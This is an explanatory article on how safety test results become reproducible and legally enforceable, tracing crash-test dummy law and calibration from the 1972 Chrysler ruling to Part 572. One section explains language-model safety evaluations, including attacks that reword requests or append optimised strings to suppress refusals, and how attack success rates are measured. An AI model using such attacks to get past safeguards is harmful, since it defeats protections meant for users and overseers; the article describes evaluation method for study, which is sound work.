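# Reproducible, calibrated and enforceable test results, from crash-test dummies to language-model safety evaluations

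## What makes a test result enforceable

Safety regulators often enforce the law with measurements. A standard sets a limit, a laboratory tests the product against it, and the result decides whether the manufacturer can keep selling the product, must recall it or must pay a fine. This works only if the result holds up when the manufacturer disputes it. American regulators, carmakers and courts have argued over that condition since the first federal car safety standards of the late 1960s. A similar question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, which researchers test by counting how often a model gives harmful answers.

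In a typical dispute, a manufacturer tests a product and passes it, then the regulator tests another unit and fails it. This can happen even when both sides are careful and honest. The two units or the two laboratories may differ, or the product may be so close to the limit that ordinary variation in test results decides whether it passes.

In one simple case, a laboratory under contract to Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, tested a left rear lamp from a 2019 Tesla Model 3. It measured the brake light and turn signal at 321.47 candela (a unit of brightness in a given direction), above the American limit of 300. Tesla and its supplier tested other left rear lamps, and according to Tesla's petition, summarised in the Federal Register (2025), the Canadian sample was the only one found over the limit. Tesla still decided to recall about 6,025 cars. It then asked the American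 regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to excuse it from notifying owners and fixing the lamps, arguing that most drivers cannot see a difference in brightness of 25% or less and this lamp was only 7% too bright. The agency had not ruled on the request when it published the notice.

Figures for another Tesla part, a headlamp, show how much units can vary. The standard allows a low beam no more than 125 candela in a zone well above the road. Transport Canada's laboratory measured 171.27 from one left headlamp. The supplier, Marelli, tested 25 lamps for each side, and NHTSA (2026) reported ranges of 117.5 to 160.3 candela on the left and 136.2 to 230.1 on the right. At least one left lamp was therefore within the limit, so a manufacturer who tested only that lamp would have passed a design that a regulator testing almost any other lamp would have failed. The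 Canadian reading is also about 11 candela above Marelli's highest for a left lamp. Perhaps the lamp tested in Canada was unusually bright, or perhaps the Canadian equipment gave higher readings than Marelli's, but one reading of one lamp is not enough to tell which.

Tesla learned of the failure in January 2024 and decided on a recall that March, according to its *Chronology of the Noncompliance Determination* (2026). But it asked for an exemption in this case too, and the agency did not refuse until July 2026. The recall that followed covered 20,349 cars (The Next Web, 2026).

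### The maker certifies, the agency tests later

These disputes take the form they do because American carmakers certify their own vehicles before the government tests them. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a vehicle must meet every applicable standard, and its maker must use "reasonable care" in certifying that it does. NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance. It typically enforces the standards by buying and testing new vehicles that the maker has already certified (NHTSA, 2020), so a model may be on the road for years before an official laboratory tests it. In the European Union, by contrast, authorities check a vehicle against the standards and approve it before anyone may market it, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*.

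Manufacturers and the agency also work under different rules of evidence. A manufacturer may certify from crash tests, computer simulation or engineering analysis, so long as the choice was reasonable. The agency must use the test procedure written into the standard whenever it can run it, because the industry is entitled to know in advance how compliance will be measured. A manufacturer's own passing result therefore does little to establish compliance, since the vehicle has to pass when the agency tests it. Manufacturers were already allowing for this in 1971, when the agency remarked that they normally set their own test conditions slightly on the "adverse side" of the required level.

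NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes how the agency's compliance office has contract laboratories test vehicles and equipment. The office buys vehicles from dealers and picks equipment at random from factories, distribution centres and shops, so that the sample resembles what a customer would get. The laboratory follows detailed written instructions, which have a weaker status than the standard itself. The office can change them without notice, and a manufacturer cannot rely on them as a right. If a unit appears to fail, the manufacturer may review the procedure, the instruments' calibration and the detailed results, examine the failed item and question the laboratory's staff. An agency engineer then analyses the data. If the evidence of a violation is strong and the manufacturer announces no recall, the case can proceed to an initial decision, a public hearing and a final decision by the head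 of the agency.

Few cases go that far, and mandatory recalls are extremely rare. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*, counted 997 American recalls of vehicles and equipment in 2025, 88% of which manufacturers started without any influence from the agency. Even so, a manufacturer deciding whether to give in to the agency has reason to consider whether its number would be accepted at a hearing or in court.

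A recall and a fine also require different findings. Reasonable care may protect a manufacturer from civil penalties, but it does not remove the duty to tell owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. BMW's dispute with NHTSA over the MINI Cooper raised both issues. In October 2014 a Cooper failed the agency's side-impact test because the spine of a crash-test dummy the size of a small woman accelerated more than the standard allows. BMW answered that it had based its certification on tests of a heavier model, the Cooper S, and that the Cooper would comply if tested at the higher weight. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to BMW of North America, LLC* recounts that the Cooper passed at that weight in July 2015, but only after BMW technicians had put foam padding in its rear side panels that no customer's car had. The Cooper S failed when it was tested without padding at the weight BMW had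 specified.

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2015), BMW accepted a $40 million penalty. It had to pay $10 million at once and spend another $10 million on measures such as dealer training. The remaining $20 million would fall due only if BMW violated the order or broke the rules again. BMW admitted that it had reported the violation late and had sent recall notices and reports late, so the fine was for how it had handled the result. The reliability of the test still matters, because a manufacturer must report within five working days of when it knew or should have known that its vehicles did not comply, and that date would be hard to establish if nobody could trust the test reading.

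### Five words and a kitchen scale

The Safety Act requires standards to be stated in "objective terms". Since 1972, when a federal appeals court rejected an underspecified crash-test dummy, the agency has interpreted this requirement as covering both the wording of the rule and the quality of the measurement. Engineers describe that quality with a few terms, which can be explained using a kitchen scale.

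If a cook weighs the same bag of flour ten times on the same scale, *repeatability* is how closely the ten readings agree. *Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when different laboratories, operators or instruments run the same test, as when neighbours weigh the bag on their own scales. Reproducibility is usually worse, because each kitchen adds its own errors. For crash-test dummies the terms are slightly narrower, since the dummy is itself a measuring instrument. *The Process of Evalution and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies* (Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly), an account by agency staff of how a dummy enters the regulations, defines repeatability as the similarity of responses from one dummy in repeated tests, and reproducibility as the similarity of responses from several dummies.

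Readings can agree with each other and still be wrong. A kitchen scale that shows 507 grams every time for a 500-gram weight has excellent repeatability but is always 7 grams out. *Calibration* means comparing an instrument with a known reference to find such errors, then recording or correcting them. The reference must itself be checked against a more accurate one. *Traceability* is an unbroken, documented chain of these calibrations from the kitchen scale to a national or international standard. *Accreditation* covers a laboratory's people and methods as well as its equipment. An outside body examines the laboratory and formally recognises that it is competent to run certain named tests.

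Repeatability alone can mislead. Rhule and colleagues give the example of a dummy whose ribs cannot move more than 50 millimetres. If every impact pushes the ribs to the stop, every test records 50 millimetres, and the repeatability statistics look perfect even though the measurements no longer show any difference between impacts.

### Whether the test measures what matters

None of these five terms establishes whether the test was worth running. A cook can weigh flour to the gram on a calibrated scale and learn nothing about whether it is fresh. *Validity* is how well a test measures what its users want to know. For a dummy, it depends largely on biofidelity, which is how closely the dummy's response to a crash matches a human body's. Rhule and colleagues are right to assess biofidelity separately from repeatability and reproducibility, because a steel post could do very well on both and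 still be useless for predicting injuries.

The headlamp case ultimately depended on whether Tesla's test was valid. Tesla drove two cars with the over-bright lamps through a test of direct glare and reported that they stayed within its limits. The agency did not accept that the test was relevant or that it covered enough conditions. The 125-candela limit exists partly to prevent veiling glare, the haze a driver sees when rain, snow or fog scatters light, but Tesla had run a single scenario on a dry road under a clear sky. Measuring direct glare more carefully would not have helped, because the test did not address veiling glare. With the rear lamp, too, Tesla disputed what the reading meant for safety rather than the reading itself, arguing that drivers would not notice a 7% difference.

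### How a language-model safety evaluation works

A safety evaluation of a language model also produces a number that someone might compare with a limit. It usually tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests, even when a user tries to trick it. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) traced the evaluation process from beginning to end in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*.

A language-model safety evaluation begins with a set of harmful requests. The common public sets contain only about 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 requests. The evaluator then fixes the test setup, which is everything around the model: the hidden formatting that marks where a user's message begins, any standing instructions to the model, the software, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. In many evaluations the setup includes an attack,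 which may be a rewording of the request or a string of characters that a program has found by trial and error to make refusals less likely.

The model then answers by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this *sampling*, the model can refuse a request one time and provide instructions the next, even if nothing has changed.

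*Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens over unlikely ones. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model can open its answer with only two words, "Sorry" at 70% and "Sure" at 30%. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 2, the chance of "Sure" rises to about 40%, and at 0.5 it falls to about 16%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer would always open with "Sorry".

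A grader then decides whether each answer counts as harmful. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or a second language model. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts scored as successful. Some evaluators instead report the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts worked, which can change the figure a great deal. If each answer had an independent 30% chance of being harmful, ten attempts at the same request would produce at least one harmful answer about 97% of the time.

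Beyer and colleagues calculated the uncertainty for an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. The success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even if the model always answers a given request in the same way. Sampling adds more noise. They also ran one attack on one small model from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under several setups that a competent researcher might choose. Across the five setups with a system message (the standing instructions), the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A regulator with a limit of 80% would have passed the model under four of those setups and failed it under the other.

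Validity is a separate problem here too. The requests in common test sets are mostly short, repetitive and in English, while real users write in many languages and have long conversations. There is also no universal definition of harm. One widely used set includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, so a model that answers them may be doing what its developer intended.

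### What a challenger can ask

A manufacturer whose car fails a crash test and a developer whose model has a high attack success rate can ask whoever produced the result much the same questions.

1. Did the regulator specify the test? BMW's first line of defence was that the laboratory had used the wrong vehicle weight. For a language model, the specification would have to cover the whole setup, down to the hidden formatting and the number of attempts.
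2. Was the instrument sound? Laboratories typically check a dummy immediately before and after a crash test. The nearest thing to an instrument in a language-model evaluation is the grader, and the equivalent check would compare its verdicts with answers whose correct classification is already settled.
3. Would another laboratory agree? A *round-robin study*, in which several laboratories test the same or matched items by one method, can answer this with a figure.
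4. Was the laboratory competent? Accreditation is evidence that it was. So is a good result in a *proficiency test*, a round robin that checks the laboratories where a round-robin study checks the method.
5. Did whoever set the limit have the error in mind? A *decision rule* states how to allow for measurement uncertainty in calling a result a pass or a fail. If a reading has to clear the limit by more than the laboratory's uncertainty before it counts as a failure, Tesla's rear lamp, 7% over, fails when the uncertainty is 5% of the limit and escapes when it is 10%. A model with 75 successes on 150 requests would be in the same position against a limit of 45%.

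## A court rejects the first crash-test dummy (1966 to 1973)

In the 1966 Safety Act, Congress required safety standards to be practicable, to meet the need for safety, and to be stated in "objective terms". A House committee explained in its report on the bill that objective terms were needed so that measurement, not subjective judgment, would settle whether a vehicle complied. The Act does not define "objective", and the word's meaning became a serious question a few years later, when the agency decided to judge cars by the readings of crash-test dummies.

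### A standard that depended on a dummy

Standard 208 began in February 1967 as a rule about installing seat belts. In the early 1970s, only about 20% to 30% of occupants wore a lap belt, and only 1% to 5% wore a lap and shoulder belt together. The agency therefore moved to require *passive restraints*, which protect people who take no action. In practice this meant airbags. The agency's March 1971 rule let manufacturers choose between several systems at first, but required passive protection for every occupant from 15 August 1975.

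The Act calls for performance standards, so the agency specified how well a car had to protect people and left the choice of hardware to the manufacturers. The Sixth Circuit reviewed the rule in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) and described its tests. A car hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, both head-on and at an angle of 30 degrees, and was struck in the side by a barrier moving at 20 miles per hour. Instruments in the dummies took readings from the head, chest and upper legs. The chest could not decelerate at more than 60 g (60 times the acceleration of gravity), except in very brief peaks, and the load on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. For the head, a "severity index" calculated from the strength and duration of the decelerations could not exceed 1,000. The dummies also had to stay inside the car in a rollover test.

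These limits applied to a dummy's readings, so the agency had to specify which dummy to use. It chose the one described in J963, a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) titled *Anthropomorphic Test Device for Dynamic Testing* (1968). J963 set basic criteria for the dummy's weights, dimensions and ranges of motion. The device was to resemble a human body only in size, shape, mass and the way its parts moved. *The First Standard Automotive Crash Dummy* (Starkey, Young and colleagues, 1969) reports that a task force spent nearly three years choosing values from limited data. The task force had to work out by experiment how to distribute the dummy's mass and how to test the springiness of its chest.

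J963 left much of the design to the dummy's builder. The head had to be geometrically similar to a human head, with a cavity for instruments and a pliable covering of appropriate shape, but SAE did not specify how thick the covering should be or how it should respond to a blow. *Third Generation of Automotive Test Dummies* (1970) describes a dummy that complied with all of J963 despite having a completely new head and a new type of neck. Two laboratories could therefore follow J963 and run crash tests with quite different dummies.

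### The carmakers' challenge

Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and an association of car importers challenged the rule in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Detroit. They argued that airbags were not ready, that seat belts protected people better, and that a J963 dummy would not give consistent results.

The Sixth Circuit decided the case on 5 December 1972 and rejected the first two arguments. The judges held that the agency could require technology that did not yet exist, because otherwise manufacturers could block an improvement by not developing it. Belts did better than airbags in some crashes and worse in others, and the agency was entitled to consider how few people wore belts. The court therefore upheld the requirement for passive restraints itself, but told the agency to reconsider its effect on convertibles and sports cars, because a soft-top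 car could not pass the rollover test.

The agency had wanted the judges to review little more than its procedure. They insisted on examining the technical evidence too, partly to avoid leaving the standard's validity unsettled until the agency tried to enforce it. A manufacturer that sold non-complying cars faced a penalty of up to $1,000 per vehicle, with a maximum of $400,000, and a court could order it to stop selling them. Its obvious defence would be that the standard was invalid. If the courts waited for a penalty case to decide that question, the industry might spend years building cars to a rule without knowing whether it was valid.

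### What "objective" had to mean

The carmakers won on the issue of the dummy. Judge John Peck, writing for the majority, first reasoned that without an objective test procedure, a manufacturer certifying its own cars cannot know whether the agency will get the same results.

Peck's definition of "objective" had three parts:

1. A compliance test must be capable of giving "identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated".
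2. It must be "decisively demonstrable by performing a rational test procedure". The phrase is awkward, and Rhule and colleagues later took it to mean that a reasonable procedure must be able to show the accuracy of the tools.
3. Compliance must depend on readings from measuring instruments, as opposed to people's subjective opinions.

Peck took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that had used it to criticise the dummy when the agency first proposed J963 in 1970. By the time of the lawsuit, the Center wanted the court to uphold the standard, and warned that striking down an airbag rule over its test procedure would let the tail wag the dog. Peck replied that the injury limits and test procedures were the dog, and the tail was whatever hardware a manufacturer chose to attach.

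He then identified three defects in the J963 dummy:

- **The neck.** SAE had set no adequate requirement for flexibility. A builder could make the neck very stiff or very flexible, and the choice would significantly change the forces that the instruments measured in the head.
- **The chest.** J963 included a test of the chest's spring rate, meaning how strongly it resists being pushed in, but laboratories could run this test in different ways. Two dummies could both meet the literal requirements and record very different peak decelerations.
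- **The head.** Without specific requirements for its construction, the force reaching the accelerometer (the instrument that measures acceleration) could vary from one dummy to another.

The chest defect affected the reading that the agency had limited to 60 g, and the other two affected the severity index. All three were mainly problems of reproducibility. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had tentatively concluded that existing dummies could achieve some repeatability. Peck relied on the gaps in the specification and on what engineers and the agency had said about them, and gave no figure for how large the differences were in practice.

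Earlier statements about J963 damaged the agency's case. SAE's own dummy subcommittee had met in May 1971, two months after the agency published its rule. According to the minutes, J963 was meant to specify a research tool and was therefore written in general terms. The subcommittee thought that until someone produced a more definite specification, J963 could serve only "as a guide rather than as a rigid set of specifications". A federal laboratory that became part of NHTSA reached a similar conclusion that September. General Motors, which was not a party to the lawsuit, had sent the agency a list of changes it considered necessary before any dummy would give consistent results. The Center for Auto Safety had said in 1970 that anyone who wanted a J963 dummy would have to hire an engineer to finish designing it.

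When the agency proposed J963 in May 1970, it conceded that the specifications "may not provide totally reproducible results" but said they were the most complete available. It gave much the same answer that November and again in March 1971, when it promised to issue better specifications. In October 1971 it acknowledged that J963 did not completely define the characteristics that might affect a dummy's performance in a crash, but kept it. As Peck observed, the agency had never claimed that its test was fully objective.

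### An "illusory" promise

In October 1971, the agency had tried to reassure the carmakers about cases where a model passed the manufacturer's test but failed the agency's. It said it would not treat its own test as proof of a violation if it investigated and concluded that the manufacturer had tested properly, with dummies that met the specifications, and that the dummies accounted for the different results.

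This would have been hard to apply. Suppose a manufacturer recorded a severity index of 950 and the agency recorded 1,050, using dummies that both met J963. The difference might come from the dummies' necks, the cars, or small differences between the two crashes. J963 did not specify how stiff a neck should be, so the agency's engineers could not check either dummy against a correct value. The manufacturer's liability would depend on their opinion about the cause.

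The Sixth Circuit called the promise "illusory" for this reason. It counted as many as three subjective judgments that the agency would have to make, including the decisive one about whether the dummies had caused the difference. The Act was supposed to remove such judgments from decisions about compliance. The promise was also unnecessary. The agency had acknowledged that the law allowed it to specify the dummy's design with blueprint-type drawings, because the dummy was a test instrument and not a regulated product, but it had thought this undesirable at the time.

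Peck gave equally little weight to the promise of better specifications. He held that the agency could force manufacturers to develop a new safety device, but not to develop the device for testing it at the same time.

The carmakers had also challenged the dummy's validity, arguing that it poorly predicted what happens to a human body, and had claimed that the standard was unconstitutionally vague. The judges did not need to decide either point and left both open. Their ruling concerned the consistency of the readings, so a dummy with a neck quite unlike a human one could have met their objection, as long as every laboratory used the same neck.

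### Judge Miller's dissent

Judge William Miller agreed with his colleagues about airbags but would have upheld the whole standard, because he thought they had misread the Act. One section referred to "motor vehicle safety standards" separately from methods for testing whether vehicles comply with them, and the requirement for objective terms mentioned only the standards. He concluded that the limits on chest deceleration, leg load and head severity had to be objective, but the dummy did not.

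Miller thought "objective" meant measurable. The House committee had written of determining compliance by measurement, and a Senate committee had given the measurable performance of a brake system as an example of what a standard should cover. In his view, numerical limits clearly qualified. He added that a test's objectivity was a matter of degree, and that a test somewhat less objective than the standard might still give valid results.

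Miller used the rollover test to show what was wrong with the majority's definition. An inspector could see whether any part of a dummy had left the passenger compartment. Miller argued that this was a sound measurement, yet it would not count under a rule that allowed only instrument readings.

Miller's argument about the burden of developing tests was perhaps his best. In 1966 the carmakers' trade association had asked Congress to limit the agency to standards based on devices and techniques that were available, or could be within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Congress refused. Peck relied on that refusal to hold that the agency could make manufacturers invent new restraints. But the rejected clause had also covered "the methods of testing for compliance". Miller accused the majority of giving carmakers the protection on test methods that Congress had refused them.

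He also thought the majority misunderstood how technology develops. Nobody had needed such a sophisticated dummy before the airbag, so it made sense for the two to improve together. In his view, the agency only had to give manufacturers a complete specification within a reasonable time before the rule took effect, and it had the power to make industry help produce it. The Senate committee had expected more than 50,000 people to die on the roads in 1966, and Miller believed the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could prevent many such deaths.

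### How the two readings hold up

Miller was right that the majority's definition was too strict. No crash test gives identical results every time if they are measured finely enough. Peck did not hold the agency to that requirement. When he sent the rule back, he asked for specifications that would assure "comparable results among testing agencies", which laboratories can achieve. He also gave way on the rollover test, accepting in a footnote that a simple visual check is objective if it leaves no room for disagreement about the result. By that standard, observers have to agree. An instrument is usually the surest way to achieve this, but it isn't essential.

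Miller's separation of the limit from the test is harder to defend for a dummy than for a headlamp. A candela means the same thing whichever light meter a laboratory uses, so a faulty meter can give a wrong reading without changing the limit. A limit of 60 g on a dummy's chest also uses a well-defined unit, but the agency had not defined the chest itself, and how sharply a chest decelerates depends partly on how stiff its builder made it. The same car might pass with one builder's dummy and fail with another's, and nobody could say which reading was the true one. By leaving the chest undefined, the agency had in effect left the limit undefined too, which made it of little use to a manufacturer.

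Judges have since continued to link the standard to its test, as the majority did, but have not insisted on identical results. In the Sixth Circuit's *National Truck Equipment Association v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2013), makers of specialised trucks challenged a rule on the strength of vehicle roofs. The court still used the criteria from the Chrysler case, and it asked whether the roof-crushing test itself was objective. It found the test "sufficiently objective" and had no doubt that a laboratory could repeat it. It also discussed a 1978 decision in which another federal appeals court held that manufacturers were entitled to test criteria they could rely on with certainty. A second Chrysler case, in 1998, again raised the question of how much detail such criteria need.

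### From J963 to Part 572

The 1972 ruling removed only the paragraph that required a J963 dummy and left in force the parts of the standard that could work without one. The deadline for passive restraints depended on the dummy, so the court ordered the agency to delay it until a reasonable time after issuing a proper dummy specification.

Ford soon returned to the same three judges. The agency had given manufacturers a temporary alternative to passive restraints, an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. The belts for the driver and the right front passenger had to meet the injury limits of Standard 208, which meant testing them with the rejected dummy. Both sides agreed that this requirement was invalid. Ford argued that there was now no way to test those belts and that the agency should have to reconsider the whole interlock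 rule. The agency answered that the belts could instead meet Standard 209, an older set of detailed requirements for properties such as the width, strength and stretch of the webbing.

In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit agreed with the agency. The judges admitted that the arguments were almost evenly balanced and that they had decided partly on practical grounds, since nobody objected to the interlock itself and sending the rule back would only delay it. As a result, the agency could check whether a front belt was strong enough, but could no longer require a crash test to show how well it protected its wearer.

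Work on a replacement dummy was already well advanced. On 2 April 1973 the agency proposed the Hybrid II, which General Motors had developed with Alderson Research Laboratories, and it made the choice final on 1 August. *Safety Sells*, a history of the airbag rules hosted by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, calls this rapid for a federal agency. The agency had known for more than two and a half years before the ruling that J963 might not give reproducible results, but it replaced J963 only after losing in court, and then within eight months. The ruling probably sped up the change, although the agency could hardly have moved so fast without a dummy that someone else had developed.

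That history supports Miller on one point, since a carmaker did help to develop the test instrument, and General Motors had built 1,000 cars with airbags before the agency settled on a dummy. But General Motors had planned to sell up to 100,000 airbag cars in the 1974 model year. In June 1973 its president, Edward Cole, wrote to the government that the company could not meet this goal, because there was no final standard to certify the cars against and the proposed one did not match the Hybrid II in every detail. The final rule dealt with the company's objections, and Cole then offered 50,000 cars. General Motors had other reasons to hesitate, including a study by its own engineers that found airbags no better at saving lives than seat belts when people wore them. Still, Cole's letter fits the majority's view that a manufacturer needs a settled test before it can commit to a product.

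The agency specified the Hybrid II in a new part of the federal regulations, *49 C.F.R. Part 572*, which it created for dummies and similar devices. Part 572 imposes no duties by itself. A dummy acquires legal force when a safety standard calls for its use. The injury limits stay in the standards, in Part 571. On paper this resembles Miller's division between the limit and the test, but the agency now had to specify both in a regulation.

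The Code of Federal Regulations' *49 C.F.R. Subpart B* defines the Hybrid II in more detail than J963 gave for its dummy, with about 250 drawings and specifications grouped under nine assemblies from the head to the legs. Part 572 also sets performance tests that a dummy must pass, since two dummies made from the same drawings can still behave differently. SAE has since cancelled J963, which it last revised as *Anthropomorphic Test Device for Use in Dynamic Testing of Motor Vehicles* (1979), but Part 572 remains in use. In January 2025 the agency amended it to change the chest jacket and spine box of a dummy the size of a small woman, according to the Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025). The jacket had problems with fit and supply, and the spine box had added noise to the readings.

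## How crash-test dummies are specified and calibrated (1973 to 2025)

Part 572 specifies a dummy through drawings and performance tests. The tests detect differences that the drawings don't show, since two rubber necks of the same shape can differ in stiffness, and a neck can stiffen with age.

### From prototype to regulation

NHTSA staff call the process of turning a prototype into a legal test instrument "federalization". Rhule and colleagues describe its steps in order of increasing cost. Engineers inspect the dummy, test its parts in a laboratory, test the whole dummy on a sled (a platform that reproduces the jolt of a crash without destroying a car), and finally crash it in real vehicles. A fault at any stage may force them to change the dummy and repeat earlier tests, so they try to finalize the drawings before testing starts.

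NHTSA checks the drawings by buying several dummies, taking them apart and measuring the pieces. Two manufacturers each designed half of a dummy representing a ten-year-old child, then exchanged drawings so that both could build the whole. NHTSA bought a complete dummy from each and assembled a third from the half that each company had designed. The specified weight was 77.61 pounds, plus or minus 2 pounds, and the two complete dummies weighed 77.15 and 78.08 pounds. Every segment was within its tolerance except one upper arm, which was 0.02 pounds below its lower limit.

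A dummy can enter Part 572 only after its drawings are public and free of patents or other proprietary claims. A manufacturer that wants to dispute a result can then obtain the same dummy as the agency and repeat the test.

A manual then explains how to assemble, take apart and inspect the dummy. It includes exploded views of each body segment, diagrams of where to run the sensor cables, and instructions for recognising worn parts. Technicians routinely take dummies apart, and a misaligned part or a joint tightened to the wrong setting can change the readings.

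The last step is rulemaking. NHTSA publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, takes public comments, and answers them in a final rule. It proposed the Q3s, a 14.5-kilogram dummy representing a three-year-old, in November 2013, and the final rule later added the dummy's qualification tests to Part 572 as Subpart W. Comments and petitions can be very detailed. After NHTSA adopted a small female dummy, petitioners raised points such as the radius of an impactor's edge.

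Newer dummies have been slow to complete this process. In October 2025 the list of dummies in the Code of Federal Regulations still ended with the Q3s and did not include the THOR-50M or the THOR-05F, two advanced frontal-crash dummies that represent an average-sized man and a small woman. NHTSA can use such dummies for research, but a safety standard normally cannot use their readings until Part 572 specifies them.

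### Three tests on one dummy

The Hybrid III small female, which is in Part 572, represents a woman at the 5th percentile for size, so about 95% of adult women are larger. Three of its *qualification tests*, which NHTSA has also called certification tests, cover the head, neck and chest, the same three parts that the Sixth Circuit found underspecified in the J963 dummy.

For the head drop test, a technician removes the head and hangs it with the lowest point of the forehead 376 ± 1 millimetres above a steel plate. The Code of Federal Regulations specifies the plate's thickness, width and surface roughness, and requires a smooth, instant release. The laboratory must wait at least two hours before dropping the same head again, presumably so that the skin can recover its shape. A 1-millimetre error in height changes the impact energy by only about 0.3%, so a difference between two heads' results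 is unlikely to come from the drop height.

For the neck test, the technician fixes the head and neck upside down to the end of a pendulum. The pendulum swings into a block of crushable honeycomb and stops abruptly, while the head keeps moving and bends the neck. Sensors record how far the head turns and the torque (twisting force) at the top of the neck, which together show how stiff the neck is. The laboratory tests both forward and backward bending.

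The chest test uses the whole dummy, seated upright. A 13.97-kilogram impactor strikes the chest, and the laboratory measures the force of the blow and how far the breastbone moves towards the spine.

The table gives the main limits in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020).

| Test | Height or speed | Reading | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head drop | 376 mm | Peak acceleration | 250 to 300 g |
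| Neck, bending forward | 7.01 m/s | Head rotation | 77 to 91 degrees |
| Neck, bending forward | 7.01 m/s | Peak torque | 69 to 83 newton-metres |
| Neck, bending backward | 6.07 m/s | Head rotation | 99 to 114 degrees |
| Neck, bending backward | 6.07 m/s | Peak torque | 53 to 65 newton-metres |
| Chest impact | 6.71 m/s | Breastbone movement | 50 to 58 mm |
| Chest impact | 6.71 m/s | Peak force | 3,900 to 4,400 newtons |

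These ranges extend about 6% to 10% either side of their midpoints. The head of the average-sized male Hybrid III is dropped from the same height, and *Hybrid III Test Dummy*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, permits a range of 225 to 275 g, which is 10% either side of 250 g.

### Checking the sensors and the dummy

A dummy's readings come from accelerometers, load cells that measure force, and devices that measure how far a rib moves. Laboratories calibrate these sensors separately from qualifying the dummy itself. When Transportation Research Center Inc. (TRC) crashed a car into a barrier at 40.2 kilometres per hour with two THOR-05F dummies inside, NHTSA's report of the test covered the dummies' qualification in one appendix and the instruments' calibration in another.

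Laboratories need both checks because errors can cancel out. Suppose a small female dummy's neck is too weak, producing a torque of 66 newton-metres when the minimum is 69. If the load cell reads 6% too high, it will show about 70, and the faulty neck will appear to pass. Laboratories also have to agree on which direction counts as positive, or one might record a stretched neck as a compressed one. NHTSA therefore includes a table of sign conventions in its laboratory instructions for qualifying dummies.

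Laboratories run qualification tests just before a crash test to show that the dummy is within its limits, and again just afterwards, when they can reveal damage from the crash. If the dummy fails the later tests, the crash readings are doubtful but not necessarily wrong, since a rib might have cracked after the sensors recorded the peak. Rhule and colleagues thought it desirable, but not necessarily mandatory, for a dummy to survive the crash intact.

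Damage to the dummy is a particular problem for enforcement, because a car that protects its occupants badly also puts more load on the dummy. The dummy is therefore most likely to break in the tests that matter most to a regulator's case. NHTSA looks for dummies that can withstand forces at and above the injury limits. It tests their durability with impacts slightly more severe than it expects in a crash, and it also tests small adult and some child dummies with aggressive airbags at close range.

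### Why the limits are usually 10%

The Sixth Circuit asked for comparable results but did not say how close they had to be. NHTSA usually allows results within 10% of the average response. For an experimental set of lower legs called the THOR Lx, NHTSA engineers ran each test three times on every leg, using legs from several manufacturers. They set the limits at 90% and 110% of the average response.

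The 10% figure is largely a convention. In *THOR-50M Repeatability and Reproducibility of Qualification Tests*, Hagedorn, Martin and colleagues (2022) calculated that the limits for all Part 572 dummies average 11% either side of the midpoint. They considered setting the THOR-50M's limits at two standard deviations from the average, which would have narrowed almost every range. They kept 10% because most of the parts they tested were new, and a wider range leaves room for wear, ageing, and differences between manufacturers or between batches from one manufacturer.

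This range is reasonable for an instrument that laboratories will use for years, but it allows two dummies at opposite ends to qualify even though one reads 22% higher than the other. Their readings might differ by less in a crash, because each qualification test strikes one part of the body in one particular way. Still, a manufacturer could not rule out a sizeable difference just because both dummies had passed.

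NHTSA's way of choosing the midpoint is also somewhat circular. Nobody has a perfect dummy to compare the others with, in the way that a laboratory can check a weight against a more accurate one. For the THOR-50M, Hagedorn and colleagues set the midpoint at the average of their own tests on three dummies, all made by Humanetics. They left out data from elsewhere so that older or modified versions would not distort the result. The three dummies mostly came within 10% of the target, which is not surprising because the target was calculated from their own readings, and a new dummy from another company would be a harder test.

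### How NHTSA grades variation

NHTSA measures how far readings scatter with the *coefficient of variation* (CV), which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

CV = (standard deviation ÷ mean) × 100%

If a set of forces has a mean of 1,000 newtons and a standard deviation of 30 newtons, the coefficient of variation (CV) is 3%. Because the CV is a percentage, engineers can use it to compare the scatter of forces, distances and accelerations.

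In 2005 Rhule and colleagues gave the scale that NHTSA had historically used:

- up to 5%: excellent
- above 5% and up to 8%: good
- above 8% and up to 10%: marginal, but acceptable
- above 10%: poor and unacceptable

By 2022 the agency's studies used CV thresholds for action. Engineers did nothing if the CV was below 5%, looked for the cause if it was between 5% and 10%, and reviewed the whole procedure and inspected the dummies if it was above 10%. This is stricter in one respect, since a CV of 6% used to count as good and now prompts an investigation.

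The 5% threshold suits limits of 10% either side of the mean. If readings follow a bell curve and the CV is 5%, the limits are two standard deviations from the mean and about 95% of readings will fall inside them. At a CV of 10%, only about 68% will.

Results from the ES-2re, a side-impact dummy, show why NHTSA tests more than one dummy. Engineers dropped the heads of two ES-2re dummies five times each. The coefficient of variation (CV) for peak acceleration was 1.1% for one dummy and 1.6% for the other, both excellent. The CV for all ten readings together was 5.4%.

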